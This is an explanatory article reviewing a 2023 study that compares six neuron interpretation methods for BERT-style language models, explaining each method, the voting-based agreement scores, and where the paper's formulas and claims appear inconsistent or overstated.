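# Fahim Dalvi and colleagues on evaluating neuron interpretation methods for language models

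## What do neuron interpretation methods do, and how do the six compared here work?

A neuron interpretation method finds which neurons, the individual numbers inside a neural network, go with a given concept, such as the past tense or the names of countries. Researchers use these methods mainly on language models, which turn each word into a list of numbers and use those lists to compute their output. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), Yimin Fan of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Fahim Dalvi and Nadir Durrani of the Qatar Computing Research Institute, and Hassan Sajjad of Dalhousie University compare six such methods. Nobody has a list of the correct neurons to check results against, so they score each method by how closely its choices match those of the others.

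### Neurons, concepts and rankings

The comparison includes a 12-layer version of BERT, a model Google released in 2018. For every word in a sentence, each layer computes a vector of 768 numbers, and each position in that vector is a neuron. The value of neuron n for word w is its activation, written z(n, w). Activations depend on the sentence, so "left" produces different values in "she left early" and "the left bank".

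A concept is a labelled property of words, such as being a past-tense verb. The part-of-speech data that Fan and colleagues used contain 40,137 labelled words, of which 1,742 are past-tense verbs. In this example, C is the set of past-tense verbs and Ĉ is the set of all other words. A method gives every neuron n in a layer a score R(n, C) for how strongly it is associated with the concept, then ranks the neurons by score. Fan and colleagues compare only the top 10, 30 or 50 neurons of each ranking.

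Some neurons are easy to interpret by eye. In *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (2023), Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani give the example of neuron 624 in layer 9 of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They label it a past-tense neuron, and the five words that activate it most are "supplied", "deposited", "supervised", "paled" and "summoned". Many concepts are not represented by a single neuron. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2022), Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi use the term "focused neurons" for those that each learn a single concept, and "group neurons" for sets that represent a concept only in combination. Someone who knew which neurons to target could remove redundant ones to shrink a model, or alter a few activations to reduce a bias.

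A layer of 768 neurons has about 2 × 10²² different sets of ten, too many to test one by one. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, note that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. All six methods are therefore shortcuts. Two of them, Probeless and the IoU method, are corpus-based methods that compute a statistic directly from recorded activations. The other four train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations, and use the trained probe to rank the neurons.

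### Probeless

Probeless comes from Antverg and Belinkov. Fan and colleagues print its score as

R(n, C) = μ(C) − μ(Ĉ)

where μ(C) is the neuron's mean activation over past-tense verbs and μ(Ĉ) its mean over all other words. The method needs no training, only averaging and sorting. It rests on the assumption that a concept shows up as a shift in a neuron's mean, and it scores each neuron without regard to the rest. A neuron that swings to both high and low extremes on past-tense verbs, and stays near zero elsewhere, may have equal means and so escape notice. The score also makes no allowance for scale. A neuron with a wide range of activations can outrank one with a narrow range that separates the two sets of words more cleanly.

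The original formula is different in one respect that matters. Antverg and Belinkov take the absolute value of the difference:

R(n, C) = |μ(C) − μ(Ĉ)|

(Their general version sums these differences over every pair of values an attribute can take. For tense, it would compare past with present and leave out words that have no tense.) Three invented neurons show how the missing bars affect a ranking.

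| Neuron | Mean on the concept | Mean off the concept | Signed difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 (first) | 0.7 (second) |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.9 (last) | 0.9 (first) |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 (second) | 0.1 (last) |

Neuron 2 has the widest gap of the three, yet the signed formula ranks it last, behind a neuron whose two means hardly differ. In a full layer, the neurons whose activations drop most sharply on past-tense verbs would rank at the bottom of the 768. They shouldn't, because a drop separates the two groups of words as well as a rise does, and a later layer can turn one into the other by multiplying by a negative weight.

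The signed form also appears in the official conference version of the paper and in the numerator of MeanSelect, a seventh method that the paper's appendix introduces as a case study. The absolute-value bars may have been left out by mistake. The paper refers readers to NeuroX, an open-source Python toolkit by Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani that implements all six methods, with several of the implementations written by Fan. The documented Probeless code in NeuroX takes the absolute value. When the data have many labels, it adds up the absolute differences between the concept's mean and the mean of each other label, which reduces to the two-mean formula if the only labels are "past-tense verb" and "other". But the paper's evaluation code is in a separate repository, so the toolkit does not show which form produced the published scores.

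### The IoU method

The IoU method takes its name from intersection over union, the size of what two sets share divided by the size of the two combined. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas introduced it in 2020 as a way to describe what individual neurons detect, and Fan and colleagues turn it around to rank neurons for a given concept. It compares the set of words on which a neuron is highly active with the set of words that belong to the concept:

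R(n, C) = (number of words with z(n, w) > δ and w in C) / (number of words with z(n, w) > δ or w in C)

The threshold δ marks a high percentile of the activations. Suppose a neuron exceeds its threshold on 2,000 of the 40,137 words, and 1,000 of those are among the 1,742 past-tense verbs. Then 2,000 + 1,742 − 1,000 = 2,742 words are over the threshold, past-tense, or both. The score is 1,000 / 2,742, or about 0.36.

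This method assumes that a neuron signals a concept through high activations. It ignores how far an activation lies above or below the threshold. Neuron 2 in the table would also score badly here, since its activations on past-tense verbs are mostly low. Like Probeless, the method evaluates each neuron separately, so it cannot identify a group of neurons that jointly represent the concept.

The documented NeuroX code for this method instead sets to zero every activation smaller than 0.05 in absolute value, then ranks neurons by average precision. For each neuron, it sorts all words from highest to lowest activation, finds at each past-tense verb the share of words up to and including that verb that are past-tense verbs, and averages those shares. If the past-tense verbs come first, second and fourth in a list of five words, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is about 0.92.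 With a threshold just below the second word's activation, the intersection over union for the same list would be 2/3.

The printed formula depends on where the activation threshold is set, while average precision uses the full ranking of the words. The 0.05 threshold in the code only ties the weakest activations at zero, and strongly negative ones stay in the list, ranked below the zeros. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* treats intersection over union, recall and correlation as alternative measures of similarity between a vector of activations and a vector that marks where the concept occurs. On that view, the formula and the code are two different measures with the same name. The survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi treats them as separate methods and attributes average precision to a different group, Suau and colleagues. As with Probeless, the experiments may have used either the formula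 or the toolkit.

### Lasso, Ridge and LCA

Three of the probing methods use the same linear classifier. It multiplies each of the 768 activations by a weight θₙ, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the word is a past-tense verb. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. Fan and colleagues give each probe equal numbers of positive and negative examples and use 70 percent of them for training. For past-tense verbs that comes to roughly 2,440 words, not many for fitting 768 weights. A penalty on large weights therefore has a good deal of influence on the result, and the three methods differ only in the penalty:

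L(θ) = −Σ log P(correct label of w) + λ₁ Σ |θₙ| + λ₂ Σ θₙ²

The first sum runs over words and the other two over neurons. Lasso uses only the L1 penalty (the λ₁ term), Ridge uses only the L2 penalty (the λ₂ term), and Linguistic Correlation Analysis (LCA) uses both, a combination called the elastic net. All three score a neuron by the absolute value of its weight, R(n, C) = |θₙ|, so a neuron whose activation drops on past-tense verbs can rank as high as one whose activation rises.

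Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The L1 penalty is 1 whether all the weight goes on one neuron or is split evenly (0.5 + 0.5 = 1). If the neurons are only nearly identical, a slight advantage can therefore determine which one gets the weight, and the other may get none. The L2 penalty is 1² = 1 if all the weight goes on one neuron but 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if it is split evenly, so the weight spreads over both.

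Lasso drives most weights to exactly zero, so it suits concepts that sit in a few focused neurons. Ridge suits concepts that a group of correlated neurons carry together, and it leaves nearly every neuron with some weight. But this can distort a ranking based on Ridge weights. If ten nearly identical neurons share a concept, each gets only a fraction of the weight, and a single moderately useful neuron may rank above them all.

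LCA is a compromise between the Lasso and Ridge probes and uses both of their penalties. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* because they hypothesized that a network contains both focused neurons and distributed groups. They used translation and language models of a type older than BERT, and after trying different penalty strengths they settled on 0.00001 for each. With no penalty, their probe reached 94.01 percent accuracy on English part-of-speech tags. Accuracy hardly changed while both penalties stayed below 0.0001, but it fell to 46.06 percent with both at 0.01.

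Fan and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.01. The earlier figures do not apply directly, because that probe chose among many tags and was used on a different kind of model, but they do show how much the choice of these values matters. The linear probe in the NeuroX code penalises the length of the weight vector, √(Σ θₙ²), while the formula in the paper penalises the square of that length. The two versions can reach the same solutions, but only with different values of λ₂, so setting it to 0.01 has a different effect in each.

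Penalty strength also determines how close these methods come to Probeless. A probe whose weights are all zero assigns every word a probability of one half. With equal numbers of past-tense verbs and other words, the rate at which the fit improves as the weight of neuron n moves away from zero is proportional to μ(C) − μ(Ĉ), the Probeless difference. A very heavy L2 penalty keeps all weights near zero and nearly proportional to those differences. With L1, as one relaxes a penalty heavy enough to hold every weight at zero, the first neuron to gain any weight is the one with the largest absolute difference. Under such heavy penalties, a linear probe and the absolute form of Probeless therefore favour the same neurons by construction. Under lighter penalties, the probe also takes account of what the other neurons already supply, so the rankings can differ.

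### The Gaussian method

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, preferred to rank neurons by how well a probe performs with them rather than by the probe's weights, which they suspected were too sensitive to correlation between neurons, differences in variance and the choice of penalty. But ranking by performance takes a lot of computation, because one would have to train a probe on each neuron alone, keep the best neuron, train again on every pair that includes it, and so on. Choosing 50 neurons out of 768 this way takes on the order of 38,400 probes for a single property.

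Their solution was a probe that needs fitting only once. For each value of the label it fits a multivariate normal distribution to the activations, with a mean vector μᵥ and a covariance matrix Σᵥ that records how the neurons vary together. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label v for a word with activations h:

P(v | h) = N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ) P(v) / Σ N(h; μᵤ, Σᵤ) P(u)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all values u. A normal distribution has the convenient property that one can get the distribution for any subset of neurons by deleting the other entries from the mean and the matrix. No retraining is necessary. The one fit is demanding, since a covariance matrix for 768 neurons has 295,296 distinct entries, and the authors use a Bayesian prior to keep the estimate usable when words are scarce.

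The method then selects neurons one at a time. It first picks the neuron with the highest log-likelihood, meaning the one with which the probe assigns the most probability to the correct labels. Next it picks the neuron that helps most in combination with the first, then the best third, and so on. Fan and colleagues score each neuron by subtracting its position in this order from 768. The NeuroX code selects by mutual information, which is equivalent to log-likelihood when the labels are fixed. It measures this on the training words, whereas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used held-out words.

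The Gaussian method therefore differs from the other five in which neurons it ranks highly. Once a neuron is in the set, a near-copy of it adds almost nothing, so the copy may come far down the list, while Probeless would rank the two next to each other. The Gaussian method can also use differences in spread, so it can find the neuron that takes both very high and very low values on past-tense verbs. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that two BERT neurons were enough to largely separate past from present tense in English. Across 36 languages, an average of 35 out of 768 neurons captured a reasonable amount of the information about the grammatical properties they tested.

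Both of its assumptions can fail. Greedy selection never revisits a choice, so it can miss the best pair of neurons if that pair doesn't include the best single neuron. Activations also don't always follow a normal distribution. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports that the Gaussian probe's estimate of how much information a set of neurons holds sometimes fell when a neuron was added, and could even turn negative. The true amount of information cannot do this, since an extra neuron never takes away what the others already provide. The estimate falls because the fitted distribution gets worse when the new neuron's activations are not normally distributed.

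## Why not judge a ranking by classifier accuracy, and how does voting replace it?

Researchers usually test a neuron ranking by training a new classifier on only the top neurons. If a classifier that uses 30 of a layer's 768 neurons can still pick out past-tense verbs, those 30 presumably hold information about the past tense. In the standard form of the test, as Sajjad and colleagues describe it, researchers compare this classifier's accuracy with that of two others, one trained on random neurons and one on neurons from the bottom of the ranking.

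Fan and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting classifier accuracy as a test of a ranking. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task by itself and score well whichever neurons it gets. The test may also favour ranking methods that resemble the classifier. For example, a linear classifier and the weights of a linear probe both depend on the same kind of pattern in the activations.

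### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For a control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred. For instance, "left" might count as a preposition in every sentence. These tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the control task.

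| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Even the linear probe gets 71.2 percent of the meaningless tags right.

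Memorisation can also distort comparisons. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may arise because word identities are easier to read from it. Similarly, when neuron rankings are compared, a set of neurons that identifies individual words well might give higher accuracy than a set that represents the past tense itself.

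*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks, pointing out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task. The best model for a control task only memorises each word's tag, so the task is a poor imitation of a language task.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48 percent accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other experiments suggested the opposite. A language model's vectors encode word identity, so some of the success on random tags may come from the model rather than the probe.

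Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the check on high probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to probes that read a model's internal states during step-by-step reasoning. One of its controls gives all states at the same position a single random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. Researchers can therefore measure memorisation by a classifier, and it need not rule out the classifier test altogether.

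### Swapping classifiers and rankings

Earlier studies often tested a ranking with the same probe that had produced it. Antverg and Belinkov argue that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. To separate them, they paired each of seven rankings with two classifiers, one linear and one Gaussian. Six of the rankings came from three methods (a variant of LCA, the Gaussian method and Probeless), each used in its normal order and in reverse, with the worst neurons first. The seventh was random. They ran all 14 combinations on 156 configurations, each a choice of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT.

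In almost half of the configurations, every normal ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed one. In some of the others, the Gaussian classifier with random or even reversed neurons was more accurate than the linear classifier with its own best neurons. In the remaining configurations, the Gaussian classifier failed early, sometimes falling below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, and the linear classifier beat it even with a reversed ranking. Anyone who compared only the final accuracies in such cases would have preferred a deliberately bad ranking to a good one.

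Memorisation explains part of this. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian classifier was less selective than the linear one in every configuration. The configurations where the Gaussian classifier won with bad rankings included most of the part-of-speech ones. Parts of speech include many function words, such as pronouns and determiners, whose tags a classifier can memorise.

The experiments give mixed support to the idea that a test favours methods similar to it. With small sets of neurons, the linear classifier did better using the Gaussian ranking than using the linear probe's ranking, which did better only with larger sets. Probeless, the only ranking made without a probe, usually did worse than the other two, but it did best in separate intervention experiments that used no classifier.

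Accuracy contains information about a ranking, provided the classifier stays the same. Across the configurations as a whole, each classifier was significantly more accurate with a normal ranking than with a random one, and more accurate with a random one than with a reversed one.

### The test on BERT

Fan and colleagues ran the test themselves, using one linear classifier with no penalty on its weights. They averaged its accuracy over all BERT layers and part-of-speech concepts. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, guessing would score 0.50.

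| Source of the neurons | 30 neurons | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| IoU method | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the test favours probing methods and that the classifier can memorise the task, but the numbers are weak evidence for both claims. Lasso leads Probeless by 0.01 with 30 or 50 neurons and ties with it at 70 and 100. Only Ridge has a clear lead, which could mean that the test is biased towards Ridge or that Ridge picks neurons that work better together. A second classifier of a different type, as in Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The comparison also leaves out LCA and the Gaussian method, the second of which would have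 been especially informative because it uses a non-linear probe.

Random's high scores have at least two possible explanations. The classifier may be memorising, or information about parts of speech may be spread so widely that almost any 30 neurons contain some of it. Sajjad and colleagues cite earlier work by Dalvi and others, who found that 85 percent of the neurons across the pretrained models they studied were redundant. Under either explanation, Random should improve as the number of neurons grows, because extra neurons bring both more information and more weights to memorise with.

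Memorisation is probably easier for some concepts than for others. With 30 neurons, the linear classifier has 31 adjustable numbers (30 weights and a constant), so it can typically fit arbitrary labels on only about 62 points, far fewer than the roughly 2,440 training words for past-tense verbs. But the tag TO, with 1,177 examples, covers only the word "to", so the classifier just has to recognise that word. A control task on the same random neurons would have measured how much memorisation contributes, but the paper doesn't report one.

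Even so, the test distinguishes the methods' choices from random ones quite well when the sets are small. With 30 neurons, the classifier mislabels 8 percent of words using Probeless's choices and 19 percent using random ones. With 100 neurons, the figures are 4 and 8 percent.

### Why not make a list of the correct neurons?

Fan and colleagues consider it impractical to make a list of correct neurons and check each ranking directly against it. One neuron may respond to several concepts, and different sets of neurons may learn the same concept, so there is no single correct list. In the first version of the paper, from January 2023, they add that a concept may be spread over several neurons that work together, which makes it hard to annotate neurons one by one.

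Scale is another obstacle. Three models, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons, have 27,648 neurons in total. For 20 part-of-speech tags, annotators would have to review more than 550,000 neuron-tag pairs.

These are reasonable objections to a complete list, though three of the four authors had been more hopeful a year earlier. In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues called creating standard benchmarks an essential step for the field. The lack of a single correct answer also complicates any method based on agreement, because two methods could pick different sets of neurons and both be right.

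### From rankings to votes

Voting theory studies ways of combining many preferences into one decision. Computer scientists have used it to merge results from several search algorithms and to compare translation systems. Fan and colleagues treat each interpretation method as a voter and its top neurons as its votes. They hypothesize that neurons found by many different methods are more informative than others, and that agreement may therefore be a sign of correctness. In the first version of the paper, but not the published one, they caution that their scores "are not a measure of goodness of ranking".

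Rank correlations such as Kendall's τ and Spearman's coefficient can compare two rankings only if both contain the same items, and top-s lists usually don't. For example, if one method lists neurons 1, 2 and 3 and another lists 2, 1 and 4, neuron 3 has no position in the second list and neuron 4 has none in the first.

The order far down a ranking of 768 neurons is mostly noise, so correlating full rankings can hide agreement at the top. Lasso, for example, gives many neurons a weight of exactly zero, so their order is arbitrary. Kendall's τ compares how two rankings order each pair of neurons, and a layer has 294,528 pairs. If two methods produced the same top 30 in the same order but ordered the other 738 neurons at random, τ would be only about 0.08 on average, because just 22,575 pairs include a top-30 neuron. That value would suggest almost no agreement.

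### AvgOverlap

For a given concept and layer, Fan and colleagues take the top s neurons from each of six methods. They set one method aside as the test method and use the other five as voters, a procedure called leave-one-out. AvgOverlap is the mean intersection over union between the test method's set of neurons and each voter's set. Each method takes its turn as the test method, and the published averages combine the results for s = 10, 30 and 50.

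The order of neurons within a list does not affect this score. Intersection over union also gives lower values than the percentage of shared neurons. If two lists of s neurons have k in common, the value is k / (2s − k), so two lists of 30 that share 20 score 20/40, or 0.5.

### NeuronVote

NeuronVote takes account of the voters' order. It adapts the Borda count, an election system that gives candidates points according to their position in each voter's ranking. A voter's first neuron gets s points, the second gets s − 1, and so on down to 1 point for the last, while neurons outside the list get none. Adding up the points from all the voters produces a pooled ranking. NeuronVote is the intersection over union of the test method's top s neurons and the pooled ranking's top s.

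The printed formula for the pooled ranking mistakenly specifies an ascending sort, which would put the neurons with the fewest points first. Even with s = 50, five voters can select at most 250 different neurons, so at least 518 would have zero points and fill the top of the list. The method needs a descending sort, which matches the first version's description of the neuron with the most votes as the most informative.

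In an example that illustrates both scores, s = 3 and three voters rank their top neurons as (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 4) and (2, 5, 1).

| Neuron | Points from (1, 2, 3) | Points from (2, 1, 4) | Points from (2, 5, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The pooled top three are neurons 2, 1 and 5. A test method that chooses {1, 2, 5} has an intersection over union of 2/4, 2/4 and 3/3 with the three voters, so its AvgOverlap is 0.67. Its NeuronVote is 1.0 because it matches the pooled set. A method that chooses {2, 3, 4} gets 2/4, 2/4 and 1/5, for an AvgOverlap of 0.4. It shares only neuron 2 with the pooled set, so its NeuronVote is 1/5, or 0.2.

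No choice of three neurons could get an AvgOverlap above 0.67 here, because the voters disagree. NeuronVote can always reach 1.0, which helps explain why the two scores have different scales. NeuronVote can also separate methods that AvgOverlap scores equally. Choosing {1, 2, 3} gives the same AvgOverlap as choosing {1, 2, 5} but a lower NeuronVote, 0.5. The whole difference comes from one voter ranking neuron 5 second while another ranked neuron 3 third.

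Excluding the tested method's own points matters a good deal for NeuronVote. The paper's description of the procedure excludes them, but the printed formula adds up points from all the methods. If the method that chose {2, 3, 4} had ranked them (3, 4, 2) and its own points counted, neuron 3 would rise to 4 points and replace neuron 5 in the pooled top three. The method's NeuronVote would then increase from 0.2 to 0.5.

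NeuronVote uses the order of a method's ranking less than its motivation suggests. Fan and colleagues want a method to score higher if all the voters support its first-ranked neuron than if they all support its tenth. But the last step compares two unordered sets, so (1, 2, 5) and (5, 2, 1) get the same score, and only the order in the voters' lists matters. Averaging over s = 10, 30 and 50 partly makes up for this, because a method's first ten neurons appear in all three of its lists and its fortieth appears in only one.

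### What would chance produce?

Neither score means much without knowing what random choices would get. If a method picks s neurons at random from 768, each has a probability of s/768 of being in another given set of s neurons. The two sets therefore share s²/768 neurons on average. For lists of 100 this gives about 13, the same figure that Antverg and Belinkov calculated. Dividing the expected intersection by the expected union gives a close approximation to the chance level:

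(s²/768) / (2s − s²/768) = s / (1536 − s)

This comes to about 0.007 for s = 10, 0.020 for s = 30 and 0.034 for s = 50, with an average of 0.020. The same calculation applies to NeuronVote, because the pooled set also has s neurons. Fan and colleagues report 0.021 for Random on both scores, almost exactly the average expected by chance. Averaging obscures how much the chance level depends on list length. A score of 0.03 would be more than four times the chance level for lists of 10 neurons, but slightly below it for lists of 50.

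## How far did the methods agree?

Fan and colleagues ran the six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. The full results cover the 12 layers of each model and layer 0, the word vectors that enter the first layer.

The concepts come from three kinds of labelled data. The 20 part-of-speech tags range in frequency from plural proper nouns (204 examples) to singular common nouns (6,660). Fan and colleagues dropped any concept with fewer than 200 examples so the probes would train reliably. Three semantic tags cover the present tense, untensed events and intersective modifiers (a wooden table is both wooden and a table, so "wooden" is intersective). Ten chunking tags mark a word's place in a phrase, such as first or later in a noun phrase.

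Fan and colleagues used the same list lengths (10, 30 and 50) for every method because scores for lists of different lengths would not be comparable. For parts of speech alone, 20 concepts in 13 layers of three models make 780 comparisons of six rankings. The main text shows layers 1, 6 and 12, and the appendix gives every layer for parts of speech. All the tables average over concepts without a measure of spread, so they don't show whether a method agrees with the others on most concepts or very closely on a few.

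### The averages on BERT

These are the part-of-speech averages for BERT, which the paper describes as covering layers 1, 6 and 12.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| IoU method | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

For lists of 30 neurons, a method with a NeuronVote of 0.532 shares about 21 neurons with the pooled list. The Gaussian method's score corresponds to about 9 shared neurons and Random's to about 1. Both measures rank Probeless, LCA and Lasso highest, and their rankings differ only in that the IoU method and Ridge swap places.

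The NeuronVote averages don't quite match the paper's layer-by-layer scores. LCA scores 0.501, 0.544 and 0.391 at the three layers, which averages 0.479 rather than the reported 0.514. Lasso also averages 0.479, and Probeless averages 0.521. Probeless still comes first, but LCA no longer leads Lasso.

The Gaussian method has the lowest score of the six, though still eight times Random's. Fan and colleagues call for further investigation, but consider the result consistent with earlier work by Antverg and Belinkov, which they cite as finding that the method memorises the probing task. Antverg and Belinkov also conclude that the method picks some informative neurons well but "misses the rest". It passes over informative neurons whose activations don't follow a normal distribution, because adding them barely improves the Gaussian probe. It also tends to skip neurons that nearly duplicate ones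 it has already chosen. A low score may therefore mean that the method chooses different neurons from the other methods, not worse ones.

### Do the methods share over 60 percent of their neurons?

According to the abstract, the methods "share over 60% of their rankings" when they identify the most important neurons. The introduction limits this claim to the best-performing methods, and the results for individual pairs of methods on BERT support only the narrower claim.

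| Pair | Reported overlap on BERT |
|---|---|
| Probeless and LCA | 66% at layer 1 |
| LCA and Lasso | up to 64% |
| Probeless and Lasso | 55% at layer 1 |
| Probeless and the IoU method | at most 30% |
| Ridge and any other method | at most 29% |
| Random and any method | under 3% |

The six methods form 15 pairs, and the paper reports an overlap above 60 percent for only two of them. All five pairs that include Ridge fall below 30 percent. The Gaussian method is in four more pairs, and Fan and colleagues found no substantial overlap between it and any other method.

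The paper doesn't make clear what these percentages measure. It first defines overlap as intersection over union, but then uses the same symbol for a plain intersection when it introduces the pairwise comparison. A plain intersection is a count of neurons, so it has to be divided by the length of the list to give a percentage.

Random's overlap of less than 3 percent suggests that the paper measured overlap as intersection over union, rather than as the share of neurons two lists have in common. Averaged across the three list lengths, chance alone would produce an intersection over union of 2.0 percent and a share in common of 3.9 percent.

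The AvgOverlap scores are stronger evidence for the opposite reading, that the 66 and 55 percent figures are shares of a list. Probeless has an AvgOverlap of 0.262 at layer 1, so its intersections over union with the five other methods must add up to 1.31. If the percentages were intersections over union, LCA and Lasso would account for 1.21 of that. Only 0.10 would remain for Ridge, the IoU method and the Gaussian method together, although Fan and colleagues describe Ridge and the IoU method as having a small but consistent overlap with most methods. If the percentages are shares of a list, they correspond to intersections over union of about 0.49 and 0.38, which leaves a more believable 0.44 for the other three.

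The 66 percent figure therefore probably means that Probeless and LCA share about 20 neurons in lists of 30, far more than chance would produce. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods find the same focused neurons, and they emphasise in their conference poster how different the methods' mechanics are. But the methods are more similar than they look, because LCA and Lasso both use an L1 penalty, and a heavily penalised linear probe favours the same neurons as the absolute form of Probeless.

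Fan and colleagues also argue that similarity between methods doesn't inflate their scores, because Probeless and the IoU method are both corpus-based but overlap little. This is weak evidence, since Probeless compares means and the IoU method counts activations above a threshold, so they share little beyond not training a probe. LCA and Lasso, which are much more alike, are one of the two closest pairs.

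### Does Probeless always come first?

Fan and colleagues write that Probeless has the highest compatibility "across all layers and models". For parts of speech, this is true of RoBERTa and XLM-R, where Probeless has the highest NeuronVote at all 13 layers of both models, although its lead over LCA is only 0.005 at layer 3 of XLM-R. Probeless also has the highest AvgOverlap, except at three layers of XLM-R, where LCA is ahead by 0.001 to 0.004.

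On BERT, LCA has a higher NeuronVote than Probeless at 9 of the 13 layers. Its largest lead is at layer 2, where it scores 0.577 to Probeless's 0.543. Probeless leads at layers 6, 9, 10 and 12. The main text shows two of those four layers, which makes Probeless look stronger than it does in the full results. Averaged over all 13 layers, the two methods are nearly tied, at 0.535 for Probeless and 0.533 for LCA.

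Many of these gaps are too small to interpret. Random's NeuronVote should be the same at every layer, but on BERT it varies between 0.014 and 0.026. That variation is only a rough guide to the noise in the other scores, but it suggests that a lead of a few thousandths means little. On BERT, Probeless and LCA differ most clearly at layer 12, where Probeless scores 0.515 and LCA scores 0.391.

Results for the other concepts are similar. Probeless ranks first in all nine reported combinations of model and layer for chunking tags, and in six of the nine for semantic tags. The exceptions are layers 1 and 6 of BERT, where LCA is ahead, and layer 12 of XLM-R, where Ridge is narrowly ahead (0.473 against 0.464). Fan and colleagues overlook these exceptions when they describe the semantic results as "identical trends". With only three semantic tags, one unusual tag could change an average considerably.

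The abstract's phrase "most consistent" describes Probeless better than "highest across all layers and models". Probeless ranks first or close to first almost everywhere, and no other method does so on all three models.

### What happens at the last layer?

LCA and Lasso agree with the other methods much less at layer 12 than at the layer before it. The table shows NeuronVote scores for parts of speech.

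| Method | BERT 11 | BERT 12 | RoBERTa 11 | RoBERTa 12 | XLM-R 11 | XLM-R 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.509 | 0.515 | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.548 | 0.497 |
| LCA | 0.512 | 0.391 | 0.477 | 0.382 | 0.485 | 0.373 |
| Lasso | 0.465 | 0.395 | 0.452 | 0.358 | 0.446 | 0.267 |
| Ridge | 0.338 | 0.360 | 0.468 | 0.516 | 0.411 | 0.455 |
| IoU method | 0.372 | 0.348 | 0.301 | 0.275 | 0.302 | 0.344 |
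| Gaussian | 0.174 | 0.183 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.033 | 0.153 |

Ridge, by contrast, rises on all three models, and at layer 12 of RoBERTa and XLM-R it ranks second, ahead of both LCA and Lasso. The pattern is similar for the other concepts. For chunking tags, for example, LCA falls from 0.469 at layer 6 to 0.300 at layer 12 on BERT, while Ridge rises from 0.289 to 0.410 on XLM-R.

The abstract's claim that the methods are "most sensitive to the last layer" is too broad. Probeless hardly changes on BERT and RoBERTa, and only the two probes with an L1 penalty drop sharply. Even for these probes, the last layer is not always the worst. LCA scores lower at layer 0 than at layer 12 on both RoBERTa (0.338 at layer 0) and XLM-R (0.262 at layer 0).

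Fan and colleagues hypothesize that the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R contain many highly correlated neurons. If five neurons carry nearly the same signal about past-tense verbs, Probeless and Ridge may select all five, while Lasso tends to keep only one or two. Lasso's list then shares fewer neurons with the other methods' lists. LCA uses both the Lasso and Ridge penalties, so it should fall in between.

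This would explain why Ridge rises as Lasso falls. The introduction and conclusion present correlation between neurons as an established cause, but the paper doesn't measure it at any layer. The hypothesis also concerns only RoBERTa and XLM-R, while LCA's largest fall between layers 11 and 12 is on BERT, where Ridge gains just 0.022.

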